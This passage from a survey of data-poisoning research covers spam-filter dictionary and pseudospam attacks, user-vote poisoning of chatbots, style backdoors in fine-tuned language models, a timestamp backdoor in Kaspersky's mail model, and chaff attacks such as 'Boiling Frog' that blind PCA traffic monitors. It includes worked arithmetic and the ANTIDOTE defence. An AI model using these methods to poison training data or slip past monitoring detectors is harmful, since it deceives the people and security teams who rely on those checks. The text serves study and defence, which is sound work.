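In *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004) added 100 words to the body of every spam message in a collection of 2,412 legitimate and 481 spam messages. They drew the words at random from the 1,000 most common in English. The share of flagged messages that really were spam fell from 84.7 to 67.1 percent, which corresponds to about 235 blocked legitimate messages instead of about 87. When the filter ignored uninformative words, the number of blocked legitimate messages rose from about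 28 to about 88.

But Stern and colleagues did not consider the attack an immediate danger, because they thought all the biggest spammers would have to cooperate. Each would be tempted to drop out, since the added words made their own advertisements more likely to be caught. Filters already trained on plenty of clean mail would also change slowly. However, slides from the makers of SpamAssassin (2004), another free filter, listed the method as an attack that "does work" if users can be made to train on the messages.

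*Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) reviewed the evidence and distinguished passive attacks, in which the spammer adds words without learning what happens to the message, from active attacks, in which the spammer gets feedback. Graham-Cumming, who worked on the filter POPFile, had tried both. Adding random words to a short spam message got only 0.04 percent of the altered messages delivered. For the active attack, he sent 10,000 messages to one user, each with a remote image that reported back if the message arrived, and trained a second filter on the results. This produced a small set of words that would get spam through. Blocking remote images is enough to stop the active attack.

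In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek used 500,000 labeled messages from Hotmail users to measure how much feedback helps an attacker. Adding random dictionary words made spam look more like spam, probably because many spammers already used them. Using words that were common in ordinary English and rare in spam, an attacker without feedback needed 112 words to get half of the blocked spam past a naive Bayes filter, a standard type that adds up separate evidence from each word. With feedback from about 62,000 test messages, 29 words were enough. The only effective remedy they found was to retrain often, so that words overused by spammers stopped counting as signs of legitimate mail. The dictionary attack exploits this remedy, since it relies on retraining to make the filter treat ordinary words as signs of spam.

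Graham-Cumming also tried to make a filter let spam through by flooding its training set with spam messages that each contained one made-up word. This made every genuine spam word rarer within spam as a whole. Getting 101 advertisements delivered took 341,700 extra messages. Graham-Cumming concluded that Bayesian poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable".

The verdict was reasonable for attacks meant to deliver spam, but the 2008 experiments removed most of the grounds for applying it to attacks that block legitimate mail. Those attacks required no feedback, and one sender could carry them out. Stern and colleagues had expected such an attack to need the whole spam industry, but 101 very long emails were enough, even when the filter also trained on ten thousand clean messages.

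There is much less evidence that anyone has used these attacks. Mason, a coauthor of the 2004 study, wrote in 2008 that spammers had still not taken up its method. Nelson reproduces several emails that colleagues received, which were full of rare words and had nothing to sell. These may have been attempts at poisoning, but Nelson says that nobody had seen enough of them to affect a large commercial filter. Spammers make money when people read their messages, and blocking other people's mail helps them only indirectly.

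### From spam to intercepted text

A triage classifier that scores intercepted text by its words could make the same mistake. If messages relevant to an investigation contain many ordinary words, the classifier may begin to flag ordinary messages and swamp analysts with false leads.

In the spam experiments, correct labels did not protect the filter. The attack emails were spam, and learning from them accurately led the filter to block legitimate mail. Newer text classifiers have the same problem. *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (2025) describes attacks on fine-tuned language models in which the attacker rewrites training texts in a particular style but keeps their labels correct. The style then works as a backdoor, a marker that triggers the poisoned behavior.

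The label "spam" is unusually easy to get, because any unwanted email qualifies, even a list of 90,000 words. An analyst would hardly mark such a list as relevant to arms smuggling. To get that label, smugglers would have to write believable messages about smuggling and work the extra words into them, which limits the number of words and draws attention to the senders. A dictionary attack, which relies on such a list, is therefore unlikely against an agency whose staff read what they label. A focused attack is more plausible, such as one that uses the standard wording of a rival firm's invoices. An agency that labels messages automatically by search terms would lose much of this protection, because a word list containing the right terms would be labeled relevant.

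Counting messages is even more misleading for intercepts than for email, because the relevant class is so small. In the earlier smuggling example, the training set has 400 relevant messages and 40,000 others. A word that occurs in 400 of the others and none of the relevant ones has a SpamBayes score of about 0.001. If the smugglers add 20 messages that contain the word, and analysts correctly label them relevant, the score rises to 0.83. Those 20 messages are 0.05 percent of the training set, but the word now appears in nearly 5 percent of the relevant messages and 1 percent of the others. Naive Bayes filters have the same problem because they compare the same two rates for each word.

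Analysts would notice the false leads, but correcting them would be slow. They would have to add about 1,600 harmless messages containing the word to the training set to bring its score back down to 0.5. Each added message would also help correct any other poisoned words it contained. Removing the 20 messages would be much quicker if someone could identify them, but the agency might be reluctant to remove genuine examples of a rare class.

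The same arithmetic makes the opposite attack difficult. Suppose a code word occurs in 20 of the 400 relevant messages and the smugglers want to make it look harmless. They would need it to appear in 5 percent of the harmless class also. If the agency draws that class at random from 50 million messages, they would have to send about 2.6 million messages containing the word. They could influence the classifier far more easily if the agency trained it instead on messages its analysts had read and marked harmless, because that set is much smaller.

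An agency's secrecy helps against active attacks, which depend on feedback from test messages. But the dictionary and focused attacks on SpamBayes needed no test messages, and neither did the attack on election mail. The attackers needed to know only the victim's language or the likely wording of the target message. Such attacks can work even if the attacker never sees the classifier's verdicts.

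The exact numbers depend on how a classifier counts words. SpamBayes ignores repetition within a message, while POPFile counts every occurrence. Virus Bulletin's *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (2006) describes how an attacker can exploit that difference to get spam delivered. A classifier that uses only metadata has no words to poison, though an attacker may be able to change the calling or travel patterns it measures. Recent research on spam filters does not settle how newer models would fare. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2025) tested six deep-learning filters, but mainly by altering the messages they had to classify rather than their training data.

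## Attacks that work through the labels

The dictionary and focused attacks need only the label "spam", which is easy to get. An attacker who wants a filter to accept spam usually needs training messages labeled "ham", so the source of the labels matters. Labels may come from users' reports, the filter's own verdicts or another automated engine, and attackers can abuse all three.

### User reports

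A pseudospam message has a harmless body and the headers of real spam. *Misleading Learners* (Nelson and colleagues, 2009) includes an attack that uses such messages to get later spam into the inbox, and Nelson's thesis gives the details. The attacker takes the body from a newspaper article, a book or a legitimate email. Because the message advertises nothing, the recipient may take it for real mail or not bother to report it, and in either case it enters the training set as ham. The filter then starts to treat the headers as signs of ham, and later advertisements with the same headers reach the inbox.

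SpamBayes scores header tokens the same way it scores words. Suppose a token found only in one spammer's headers occurs in 10 of 5,000 spam messages and in none of 5,000 ham messages, giving it a score of 0.95. If 100 pseudospam emails with that token enter the training set as ham, the score falls to 0.10.

To test the attack, Nelson took the headers of a randomly chosen spam message, attached them to the bodies of legitimate emails, and added the results to a 10,000-message training set as ham. Before the attack, SpamBayes labeled about 10 percent of the spam with those headers as ham or unsure. Once the attack emails made up 1 percent of the training set, it mislabeled more than 80 percent that way. The attack hardly affected other mail, since few other messages had the same headers, so a drop in overall accuracy would be unlikely to reveal it.

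The experiment's weak point is its assumption that users let every attack email into the training set as ham, which Nelson concedes is harder to justify than the assumption behind the dictionary attack. If users label the emails as spam instead, the filter still gets somewhat worse, and its errors on ordinary spam rise to nearly 15 percent as the attacker sends more. A likely reason is that the extra emails add to the spam in the training set without containing typical spam words, so those words seem less common in spam than before.

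Spammers who control email accounts can cast false votes themselves instead of fooling other users into doing so. Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, examined four months of users' votes at a large webmail provider and found spammers using hijacked accounts to vote "not spam" on incoming spam, which they called vote gaming. These votes let the spammers' computers keep sending longer before the provider blocked them. The paper's detection method identified 1.1 million accounts that spammers may have hijacked, with a false positive rate of 0.17 percent.

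Gmail has had the same problem. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018), who worked on Google's defenses against abuse, wrote that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein does not say how many reports each involved or whether any of them got more spam delivered. His account is good evidence that attackers try to poison a major filter, which no one has shown for the dictionary attack, but it is not evidence that they succeed.

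Bursztein recommends limiting how many training examples each user can contribute, or giving less weight to each additional report from the same user. These limits make an attack harder, but a spammer can get around them by using more accounts. If each of the 1.1 million suspect accounts in the webmail study had voted only once, the provider would still have received 1.1 million false labels.

People can also misuse spam reports to get harmless messages blocked. *SpamDam* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trained detectors for spam text messages on 76,577 examples found in users' posts on Twitter and Weibo, where anyone can post a false example. It then simulated an attacker who reports spam containing a pattern that also occurs in some organization's legitimate messages. When the attacker had poisoned 1 percent of the spam examples, the detector blocked up to 54 percent of the harmless messages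 with the pattern, while its overall accuracy fell by only 1.58 percent. An indiscriminate attack that poisoned less than 5 percent of the data had much less effect, reducing the share of spam caught by at most 1.6 percent.

Companies that run chatbots also train them on users' votes. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who can only write prompts and vote on the answers. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and upvotes the answer when it picks the false one. A few hundred such votes can be enough to make the model repeat the false statement in other contexts, with no noticeable effect on its benchmark scores. But the models were small, and in the tests with invented creatures the attacker supplied 10 percent of the 2,000 training examples. One user of a popular chatbot would normally supply a far smaller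 share.

### The model's own verdicts

Graham-Cumming's flood of one-word spam, which made genuine spam words rarer within spam as a whole, targeted a filter that trained on every message it classified. The filter used the label it had just assigned, and nobody checked that label. Graham-Cumming explains that each message in the flood had the headers of a real spam message, so the filter always classified it as spam.

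Before the attack, the filter caught 99.80 percent of the spam in a test collection. Graham-Cumming then added between 10 and 100 one-word messages for every real spam message. With 100 added per spam message, or 341,700 in total, the filter caught less than 97 percent.

The filter labeled the whole flood correctly, so more accurate labeling would not have helped. Graham-Cumming suggested deleting rare words from the filter's records or not training on every message. SpamBayes would be less vulnerable, because a word that has occurred only in spam keeps a raw score of 1 however much spam the attacker adds.

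An attacker needs far fewer messages if the filter mislabels them. Suppose the spammer whose header token had a score of 0.95 gets a few carefully worded messages past a version of SpamBayes that trains on its own classifications. The filter adds them to the training set as ham. The token's score falls to 0.50 after ten such messages and to 0.26 after 30. Each message that gets through makes the next one more likely to get through, until a user corrects the filter.

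Malware researchers call this problem self-poisoning, and it can happen without an attacker. *ADAPT* (2025) presents a way to retrain malware detectors on their own pseudo-labels while limiting the damage. The method selects pseudo-labels differently for malware and harmless programs because malware changes more over time. *LFreeDA* (2025) describes a detector that adapts to new malware without new human labels. The detector infers labels for new programs, discards those that seem unreliable, and trains on the rest. It performed as well as leading methods given correct labels for 300 of the new programs.

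Discarding doubtful labels works best against accidental errors. An attacker can look for items that the model gets wrong with high confidence, and those labels would stay in the training set. Confident errors are common enough to matter in security operations centers, where analysts sort through alerts about possible break-ins. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a language model that triaged alerts closed 31 that came from real attacks in the test data. A rule that let it close an alert only if its confidence was at least 0.9 and its estimate of the risk was below 0.9 kept 14 of the 31 open but added 4.6 false positives a day. The model could still close the other 17, which would have entered the next training set as harmless if a company had used its verdicts as labels.

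An attacker may also prefer gradual damage. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) considers models that train repeatedly on their own output while an attacker tampers with the selection of that output. The attacker aims to move the model away from its users' real preferences over many rounds, rather than make it fail outright.

### Another automated engine

Securelist's *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?* describes how researchers at the security company Kaspersky attacked one of their own models, DeepQuarantine. This neural network holds back suspicious email so that the company's main Anti-Spam engine can scan it again after an update. It examines only technical headers, including their order, the message's identifier and the name of the sender's mail program. Its training labels are the Anti-Spam engine's verdicts, which the company collects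 automatically.

The researchers imagined an attacker who wants a rival company's mail held back. The attacker sends spam with headers that imitate the rival's and puts blatant advertising or known phishing links in the body. The Anti-Spam engine correctly labels these messages as spam because of their bodies. DeepQuarantine does not examine the body, so it learns to associate the rival's headers with spam.

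To simulate this, the researchers added imitation headers to the training data. Once these made up more than 5 percent of the data, the model strongly tended to quarantine the rival's real mail. For a training set of 100 million emails, an attacker would have to send more than 5 million, which the researchers thought their monitoring would probably detect.

With a backdoor, the attack needed much less poisoned data. Some mail programs put a timestamp in the message identifier, so the researchers gave their imitations a timestamp matching the day the new model was due for release. Poisoning 0.1 percent of the data, or 100,000 messages in 100 million, was then enough to shift the model toward quarantining the rival's mail on that day. In another version they set the date a year ahead, and no test detected the poisoning, including a release test that Kaspersky developed to catch such attacks.

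Precision (the share of the model's spam verdicts that were correct) and recall (the share of spam it caught) hardly changed in these experiments. One probable reason is that the test data contained the same proportion of imitations as the training data, also labeled as spam, so each imitation the poisoned model flagged counted as correct. The rival's real mail would also be too small a part of the total for errors on it to affect the averages.

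The harm to the rival is limited because mail leaves quarantine after the second scan and reaches the recipient if it breaks no rule. A side effect might also expose the attack: when the model relied mainly on the timestamp, it held back more mail from other companies whose message identifiers also began with a timestamp.

Many malware detectors get their labels in a similar way. VirusTotal, a public service, runs each uploaded file through more than 70 antivirus programs, and developers use the results to label training data. In *Trust Under Siege*, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) took harmless Android apps and hid small files that antivirus programs recognize as malicious in a part of each app that the learning-based detectors do not examine. On average, 20 antivirus programs then flagged the app, but the detectors' input did not change. Poisoning 1 percent of the training set lowered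 the detectors' performance at low false alarm rates by 15 percent. Poisoning 0.015 percent was enough to make the detectors flag one chosen harmless app, which in some configurations took five altered copies of the app.

In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) caused malware to be labeled harmless and harmless programs to be labeled malicious. They modified programs slightly, in ways that changed the antivirus verdict but had little effect on learning-based detectors. They used 13 antivirus engines to simulate a labeling service and trained eight detectors on the resulting labels. On average, the detectors misclassified 92 percent of the targeted programs, although the poisoned files for each target made up only 0.06 percent of the training data. The detectors' average score on clean data fell by at most 0.15 percentage points. On VirusTotal itself, the researchers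 got harmless programs past the usual threshold for a malicious label. They also reduced the number of warnings for real malware, which they describe only as a potential risk.

### Labels inside an intelligence agency

Analysts decide every day whether intercepts are harmless, a question on which surveillance targets have no vote. An agency short of labels has good reason to train on the analysts' decisions. Companies' security teams already do something similar. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, includes a triage system that learns from analysts' actions at a working security operations center.

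*REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) describes another system, which uses a language-model agent to close harmless alerts at a large company. The agent follows written instructions, which the system revises to match analysts' recent decisions to dismiss or escalate alerts. The system accepts a revision only if, in a set of 100 alerts, the agent still escalates every one that the analysts escalated. On later alerts, the agent escalated everything it should have for three of the four kinds of alert tested, but only 81 percent for the other.

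This safeguard depends on the analysts being right. If an intruder deceives an analyst into dismissing an alert, the system counts it as harmless and may revise the instructions so that the agent closes similar alerts. For two of the four kinds of alert, analysts had escalated only eight or nine of the 100, so a single wrong dismissal could remove more than a tenth of the examples of real threats. Chen and colleagues assume that nobody manipulates the alerts or the labels. Two features of their system would still limit the damage, since each new round of revision uses only recent alerts and the company checks a sample of the alerts the agent has closed, though the check would not help if the same trick deceived the person doing it.

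Other triage methods learn only from what analysts considered harmless. *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) compares three methods on 74,909 analyst-labeled alerts. One is an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce typical items and treats any item it reproduces badly as suspicious. The researchers trained it on past alerts labeled harmless. If an analyst had wrongly dismissed an attack, the network would have learned to treat that attack as normal.

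An opponent can also exploit correct dismissals, as in a pseudospam attack. Suppose the smugglers from the earlier example use a standard phrase in their shipping instructions, and they start using it in routine messages too. Analysts read the routine messages and correctly mark them as irrelevant. Suppose also that the agency trains on 400 relevant messages and 4,000 that analysts have read and dismissed. If the phrase occurs in 20 of the relevant messages and none of the dismissed ones, its SpamBayes score is 0.98. Adding about 210 dismissed messages with the phrase lowers the score to 0.5, so it no longer counts as evidence either way. When the harmless examples were a random sample of all traffic, the smugglers needed about 2.6 million messages to do the same.

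For this attack to work, analysts have to read those 210 messages. They would do so only if something, such as the sender, caught their attention, and the smugglers could not tell whether it had. An analyst who kept getting dull messages from a known smuggler might also become suspicious and leave them out of the training set. But the same poisoning could happen without any plan, because weapons smugglers also send a lot of ordinary messages.

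If an agency assumes that the unread messages its triage classifier ranked low are harmless, the classifier's own verdicts become labels. The risk depends on how the agency picks its harmless examples. If it draws 40,000 at random from 50 million messages, a relevant message that the classifier missed has a 1 in 1,250 chance of being included. The risk is much greater if the agency picks examples that resemble relevant messages, which is a common way to make a classifier more precise. The missed messages are then among the most likely to be chosen, and the next model trains on them as harmless.

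GCHQ's labeling of internet connections most closely resembled Kaspersky's, because the labels came from patterns in the content while many of the agency's classifiers used only metadata. Someone who knew the patterns could send content that matched them while imitating another group's calling or browsing habits, and so lead the classifier to flag that group. Kaspersky's researchers say that an attacker needs to know which features the model uses and how its owners produce the training data. A target of surveillance would normally know neither. The attackers in the malware studies had a further advantage, because they could submit a file to the labeling service and see the verdict before using the file. The high success rates in those studies are therefore weak evidence of what a target could achieve. If an attack did succeed, though, the agency might not notice, because a poisoned model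 would still do well on test data labeled by the same patterns. To find the errors, staff would have to read and label some of the test items themselves.

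## Network traffic detectors taught to accept attacks

Some anomaly detectors train without labels, but an attacker can still poison them by adding traffic to the network they learn from. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) did this to a detector that learns the usual pattern of traffic volumes across a backbone network's links. After this integrity attack, the retrained detector would miss a denial-of-service attack, a flood of traffic meant to overwhelm its victim. Nelson's thesis describes the experiments in the most detail.

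### How the detector works

The detector comes from *Diagnosing Network-Wide Traffic Anomalies*, by Lakhina, Crovella and Diot. A backbone network connects multiple sites, and a flow is the traffic that enters at one site and leaves at another. Measuring every flow separately takes a lot of resources, but network operators already record the total volume on each link. A surge in one flow adds to the volume on every link along its route, though it is often hard to see among the other traffic.

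Links tend to get busier and quieter together, for example by day and by night, and the detector uses this pattern to find such surges. Principal component analysis, or PCA, takes a week of measurements and finds the direction in which they vary most, meaning the combination of links whose volumes change together. It then finds the direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. Lakhina and colleagues found that three or four directions captured the vast majority of the variance in each of two networks with more than 40 links. The detector treats those directions as normal and anything outside them as suspect.

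Let x be the list of link volumes in one interval, c the average list over the training week, and v₁ to v_K the K normal directions, each of length one. The residual r is what remains of x after subtracting the average and everything that lies along the normal directions:

r = (x − c) − Σ [v_k · (x − c)] v_k

The detector raises an alarm if the squared length of the residual, ‖r‖², exceeds a threshold Q. The operator chooses the false alarm rate, and the formula that turns it into Q assumes that the traffic roughly follows a normal distribution. With the rate set to one in a thousand, the detector caught all nine large anomalies in a week of traffic from Sprint's European backbone and raised one false alarm in 999 normal intervals. In a second week it caught seven of eleven.

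A network with only two links, A and B, is enough to show the calculation. Suppose each link carries 80 units of traffic at night and 120 by day. The average is 100 on each, and in the one normal direction both links change by the same amount. If a and b are the differences between the current volumes and their averages, then

‖r‖² = (a − b)² / 2

On an ordinary day a and b are both 20, so the residual is zero. A daytime flood of 100 units on link A raises a to 120, and ‖r‖² becomes 5,000. If Q is 1,000, the detector raises an alarm, as it would for any flood of more than about 45 units.

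### How chaff makes a flood look normal

Lakhina and colleagues pointed out that surges are harder to detect in flows that vary a lot, because the normal directions tend to line up with those flows. An attacker can create this variation by sending varying amounts of chaff along the route of the planned flood.

Suppose the attacker adds 80 units to link A during the day and nothing at night. Link A now alternates between 80 and 200, with an average of 140, while link B stays as it was. In the new normal direction, A changes three times as much as B. After the detector retrains on this week, the formula is

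‖r‖² = (a − 3b)² / 10

The attacker stops the chaff and launches the same daytime flood of 100 units. Link A carries 220 units, 80 above its new average, and link B is 20 above its own, so ‖r‖² is only 40. If Q is still 1,000, the detector will miss any daytime flood of up to 180 units. (A real detector recalculates Q at each retraining.)

The chaff has this effect because it varies. PCA subtracts the average before it looks for directions, so a constant extra 80 units would change c but leave the normal direction alone. Timing matters too, because

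Var(traffic + chaff) = Var(traffic) + Var(chaff) + 2 Cov(traffic, chaff)

In the example, link A's own traffic has a variance of 400 and the chaff has a variance of 1,600. If the attacker sent the same chaff at random times, the total variance would be about 2,000. Sending it when the link is busy raises the total to 3,600.

### What the attacker needs to know

Nelson compares attackers with three levels of knowledge. An uninformed attacker knows nothing about the traffic and decides at random in each interval whether to send a fixed amount of chaff. A locally informed attacker can see the volume on the link where the chaff enters the network, perhaps through a compromised router. This attacker sends chaff only when the volume x is above some level α, typically the average. The amount is (x − α)^θ, where θ sets the strength of the attack.

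A globally informed attacker knows the volume on every link during the training week and the planned flood, and can add chaff anywhere. No real attacker could know all this, and Nelson includes the case to find the limits of the method. An approximate calculation showed that even this attacker should put all the chaff on the links that the flood will use, rather than on the large flows that dominate the normal directions.

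The tests used traffic recorded in 2004 on Abilene, a US research network with 12 sites. Each week of data held measurements of all 54 links for 2,016 five-minute intervals. Nelson added chaff to one week, trained the detector on it, and then simulated a flood on each of the 144 flows in every interval of the following week, about 290,000 floods in all.

The detector missed 3.67 percent of the floods when trained on clean data. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) reported in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* that the locally informed attacker could double the miss rate by adding an average of 4 percent to the traffic on the links along the route. In Nelson's thesis, 10 percent extra traffic raised the miss rate to 28 percent for the locally informed attacker (24 percent in the 2008 paper) and 38 percent for the globally informed one. The uninformed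 attacker was the least successful. With 30 percent extra traffic, the globally informed attacker got about 90 percent of floods through, but Nelson thinks the network's operators would probably notice an increase that large.

When the locally informed attacker added 20 percent more traffic, no threshold made the detector much better than guessing. Treating more directions as normal did not help either, according to the 2008 paper.

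The percentages are relative to all the traffic on the links along the route, which other flows share, so the attacker's own flow has to grow by a larger percentage. The clean miss rate is also unusually low, because Nelson chose the two weeks in which the detector missed the fewest floods. In other weeks it often performed poorly without any poisoning, and Ringberg, Soule and colleagues, in *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, found it difficult to tune PCA to work well in practice. The experiments are therefore good evidence that chaff can ruin a detector that works, but many PCA detectors may not have worked that well even without poisoning.

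### The Boiling Frog attack

An attacker who can wait several weeks can avoid a sudden jump in traffic by using the Boiling Frog attack, which starts with a little chaff and adds more every week. The first week has so little chaff that most of it survives the weekly deletion of flagged intervals and slightly shifts the normal directions when the detector retrains. The retrained model then tolerates somewhat more chaff the next week.

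Nelson tested weekly growth factors of 1.01, 1.02, 1.05 and 1.15. The thesis first defines the factor as the growth in chaff and later as the growth in average traffic on the attacked links, and the second definition fits the results better. With 15 percent weekly growth, the miss rate rose from 3.67 percent to more than 70 percent after three weeks of poisoning. With 5 percent growth it reached 50 percent after three weeks, and with 2 percent growth it passed 50 percent within ten weeks.

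The weekly deletion removed little of the chaff. Under the three slower schedules, the detector rejected only about 5 percent of it each week. Under the fastest schedule, the detector rejected much more at first. After about a month the rate fell to the same level, because the poisoned model by then accepted most of the chaff as normal.

*Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, a short paper on the same work, describes the attack as using much less chaff but taking moderately longer. The reduction in chaff may be smaller than this description suggests. To reach a 50 percent miss rate in a single week, the attacker had to add about 18 percent to the traffic on the links, while three weekly increases of 5 percent compound to nearly 16 percent. The clearer advantage is that no single week has a large increase. An operator who compared this week's traffic with that of two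 months ago could still notice the change. At 15 percent a week, the links would carry about 50 percent more traffic after three weeks.

These tests used simulated traffic because the real Abilene traffic changed too much from week to week for the detector to work reliably. The simulation kept the daily and weekly cycles but had no long-term trend. Nelson argues that this is the best case for the detector, so real traffic should be no harder to poison. But only the attacker moved the baseline in the simulation, so poisoning a detector on a real network could take a quite different number of weeks. Researchers have also studied gradual poisoning of neural detectors and of simpler baselines, where they can calculate how fast an attacker can shift the baseline.

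### The ANTIDOTE defense

PCA is easy to mislead because variance depends on squared distances, which gives extreme values a great deal of weight. Rubinstein and colleagues' defense, ANTIDOTE, looks for the directions with the largest spread by a different measure, the median absolute deviation or MAD:

MAD = median of |rᵢ − median(r)|

For the values 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, the median is 10, the distances from it are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2, and the MAD, which is the median of those distances, is 1. If an attacker changes the 12 to 100, the standard deviation rises from about 1.6 to about 40, but the MAD is still 1. ANTIDOTE multiplies the MAD by 1.4826, which makes it equal to the standard deviation when the data follow a normal distribution. It also replaces the average c with a kind of median that works when each data point is a list of numbers.

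No simple formula gives the direction with the largest MAD, so ANTIDOTE searches for it with an existing algorithm, PCA-Grid. The algorithm starts with one direction, tries a series of angles between it and the axis for each link, and keeps the direction with the largest MAD. It repeats this over progressively narrower ranges of angles. After finding a direction, it removes that direction from the data and searches for the next.

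The second change is to the threshold. The old formula for Q assumes a normal distribution, but the residuals had more extreme values than that assumption allows. With PCA-Grid's residuals, the old formula set the threshold far too low and would have flagged a lot of normal traffic. ANTIDOTE uses a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and longer tails:

Q = m + b · ln(1 / 2β)

Here m is the median of the squared residuals in the training data, b is their spread, estimated from the MAD, and β is the false alarm rate the operator will accept. For a rate of one in a thousand, the Laplace threshold lies about 4.4 standard deviations above the center, compared with 3.1 for a normal distribution. Because m and b both come from medians, a few extreme intervals cannot raise the threshold much.

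On clean traffic, ANTIDOTE performed almost as well as the original detector, and with as little as 5 percent chaff it performed better. Its miss rate under poisoning was about half the original's at any given amount of chaff. When poisoning made the original miss 28 percent of attacks, ANTIDOTE still missed about 14 percent, nearly four times the original's miss rate on clean data.

The globally informed attack, which had done the most damage to PCA, did the least to ANTIDOTE. Nelson attributes this to the attacker having optimized the chaff for PCA. The uninformed attack worked about as well against ANTIDOTE as it had against PCA, but its effect was small compared with that of the informed attacks on PCA.

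ANTIDOTE also resisted the Boiling Frog attack better. When the chaff grew by 1 or 2 percent a week, the miss rate was below 20 percent after ten weeks. When it grew by 5 or 15 percent a week, the miss rate peaked after a few weeks and then fell, because ANTIDOTE rejected a growing share of the chaff and so kept it out of the next training set.

None of these attackers designed chaff specifically for ANTIDOTE, so the good results are strongest for attackers who do not know about the defense. Nelson doubts that any strategy could make ANTIDOTE useless, because it uses robust statistics, but leaves the worst case open.

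### The breakdown point

Statisticians measure this kind of resistance by an estimate's breakdown point, the fraction of the data that an attacker must control to move the estimate without limit. The average and the standard deviation have a breakdown point of effectively zero, because one extreme enough value can move either as far as the attacker likes. The median and the MAD have a breakdown point of 50 percent, the highest possible. An attacker who controls 499 of 1,000 values can't move the median outside the range of the other 501, but one who controls 501 values can put it anywhere.

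A high breakdown point rules out only unlimited damage. An attacker who controls 30 percent of the values can still push the median toward one end of the honest range, which may be enough to get a moderate flood past the detector. This is one reason ANTIDOTE's miss rate rose when the attacker added much less than half the traffic.

The 50 percent breakdown point is also measured in items, so it shouldn't be compared with the amount of chaff. For this detector an item is a five-minute interval, and an attacker can alter half the intervals in a week while adding only 10 percent to the traffic. The uninformed attacker came close to doing that, and Nelson says the attack still worked on ANTIDOTE because the detector cannot easily tell which half of the data is genuine when about half has shifted by a constant amount. The attacker in the two-link example also altered half the intervals, so a median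 would have given little protection.

### Whole networks and monitored groups

In some respects, these attacks would be easier to carry out against an agency than attacks on labels. An agency that collects all the metadata from a link will collect the chaff too. None of the attackers needed to see the detector's alarms, so keeping the alarms secret would not have stopped them. However, *Integrity Attack Case Study* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the attacker knows what kind of detector the network uses, and a surveillance target would usually have to guess. A wrong guess could make the chaff useless, because the attacker has to vary the quantity that the detector measures.

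ANTIDOTE is designed on the assumption that attackers have not altered most of the training data. A group that writes only a tiny part of a network's traffic can still violate that assumption, depending on what the agency counts as one item. If an item is the total volume on each link in five minutes, the group can alter most of the items by sending a little extra traffic most of the time. If an item is one phone, as it was for SKYNET, the group can alter only the items for phones it controls or contacts. Two hundred conspirators' phones among 55 million would have practically no effect on a median.

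The presumption fails when an agency builds a baseline for one group, because that group produces all of the data. Suppose the arms smugglers usually make about 20 calls a day but make 60 on the day before a shipment, and the agency wants an alert on those days. Its detector calculates the average and standard deviation of the last 30 days and flags anything more than three standard deviations above the average. Four extra 60-call days in that period are enough to prevent the alert. If the detector used the median and the MAD instead, the smugglers would need about 15 such days.

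Deceiving the robust version takes nearly four times as much effort, but no choice of statistic will prevent this if a group is willing to make that effort. If the smugglers made 60 calls every day, the baseline would be 60, and it would accurately describe their behavior. The main deterrent is that members have to keep up the extra calls for weeks, and every call gives the agency another record to examine and another chance to notice that the conversations have no purpose.

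The agency would regain some protection if only a few members knew about the deception and it kept a separate baseline for each phone, because the other phones would still show the real increase before a shipment. The agency could also compare the group with the wider population, whose traffic the smugglers do not control. GCHQ's search for phones that call only each other works this way, and the smugglers could not defeat it by varying how often they call one another. But a population baseline finds groups that are unusual all the time, including many harmless ones. It is much less useful for detecting when a group the agency already watches is about to act.

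## How far an attacker can move a baseline with a given share of the data

An attacker who shares a baseline with other people has to outweigh their data, unlike the smugglers, who produce all the data behind their group's baseline. Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated that an attacker who controls a small share of the training data for one of the simplest anomaly detectors can move its baseline only a short distance, however long the attack lasts.

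### The centroid detector and the best attack on it

A centroid detector describes each item by a list of numbers, which makes the item a point in space, and uses the average of past items as its center c. It flags a new item x if

‖x − c‖ > r

and accepts anything within the radius r. According to Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner*, the question of poisoning such detectors first came up when researchers were designing systems to catch viruses and network intrusions. Nelson and Joseph published an early analysis in 2006, which Kloft and Laskov extended.

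In Kloft and Laskov's version, the detector starts from clean data. It discards every item it flags and updates its center after every item it accepts. The radius never changes. Operators usually set it by hand after looking at the alarms, and a radius that adjusted itself would give attackers a second parameter to poison.

The attacker wants the detector to accept a particular harmful item, such as an exploit, that now lies outside the radius. They can add items but cannot change or delete anyone else's. They know how the detector works and where its center is. Kloft and Laskov think an attacker on a computer network could realistically know this, because someone who eavesdrops on the same traffic can work out roughly the same center.

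The detector discards any item outside the radius, so the best attack item lies right at the edge, on the line from the center toward the harmful item. Once the detector accepts it, the center moves slightly and the edge moves with it, so the attacker can place the next item a little further out. The Boiling Frog attack relied on the same effect.

### When the attacker sends everything

Suppose first that every new item comes from the attacker and that the detector keeps all its data, beginning with n honest items. The first attack item is one of n + 1 items and lies one radius from the center, so it moves the average by 1/(n + 1) of a radius. The second moves it by 1/(n + 2), and so on. After i attack items, the center has moved

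1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

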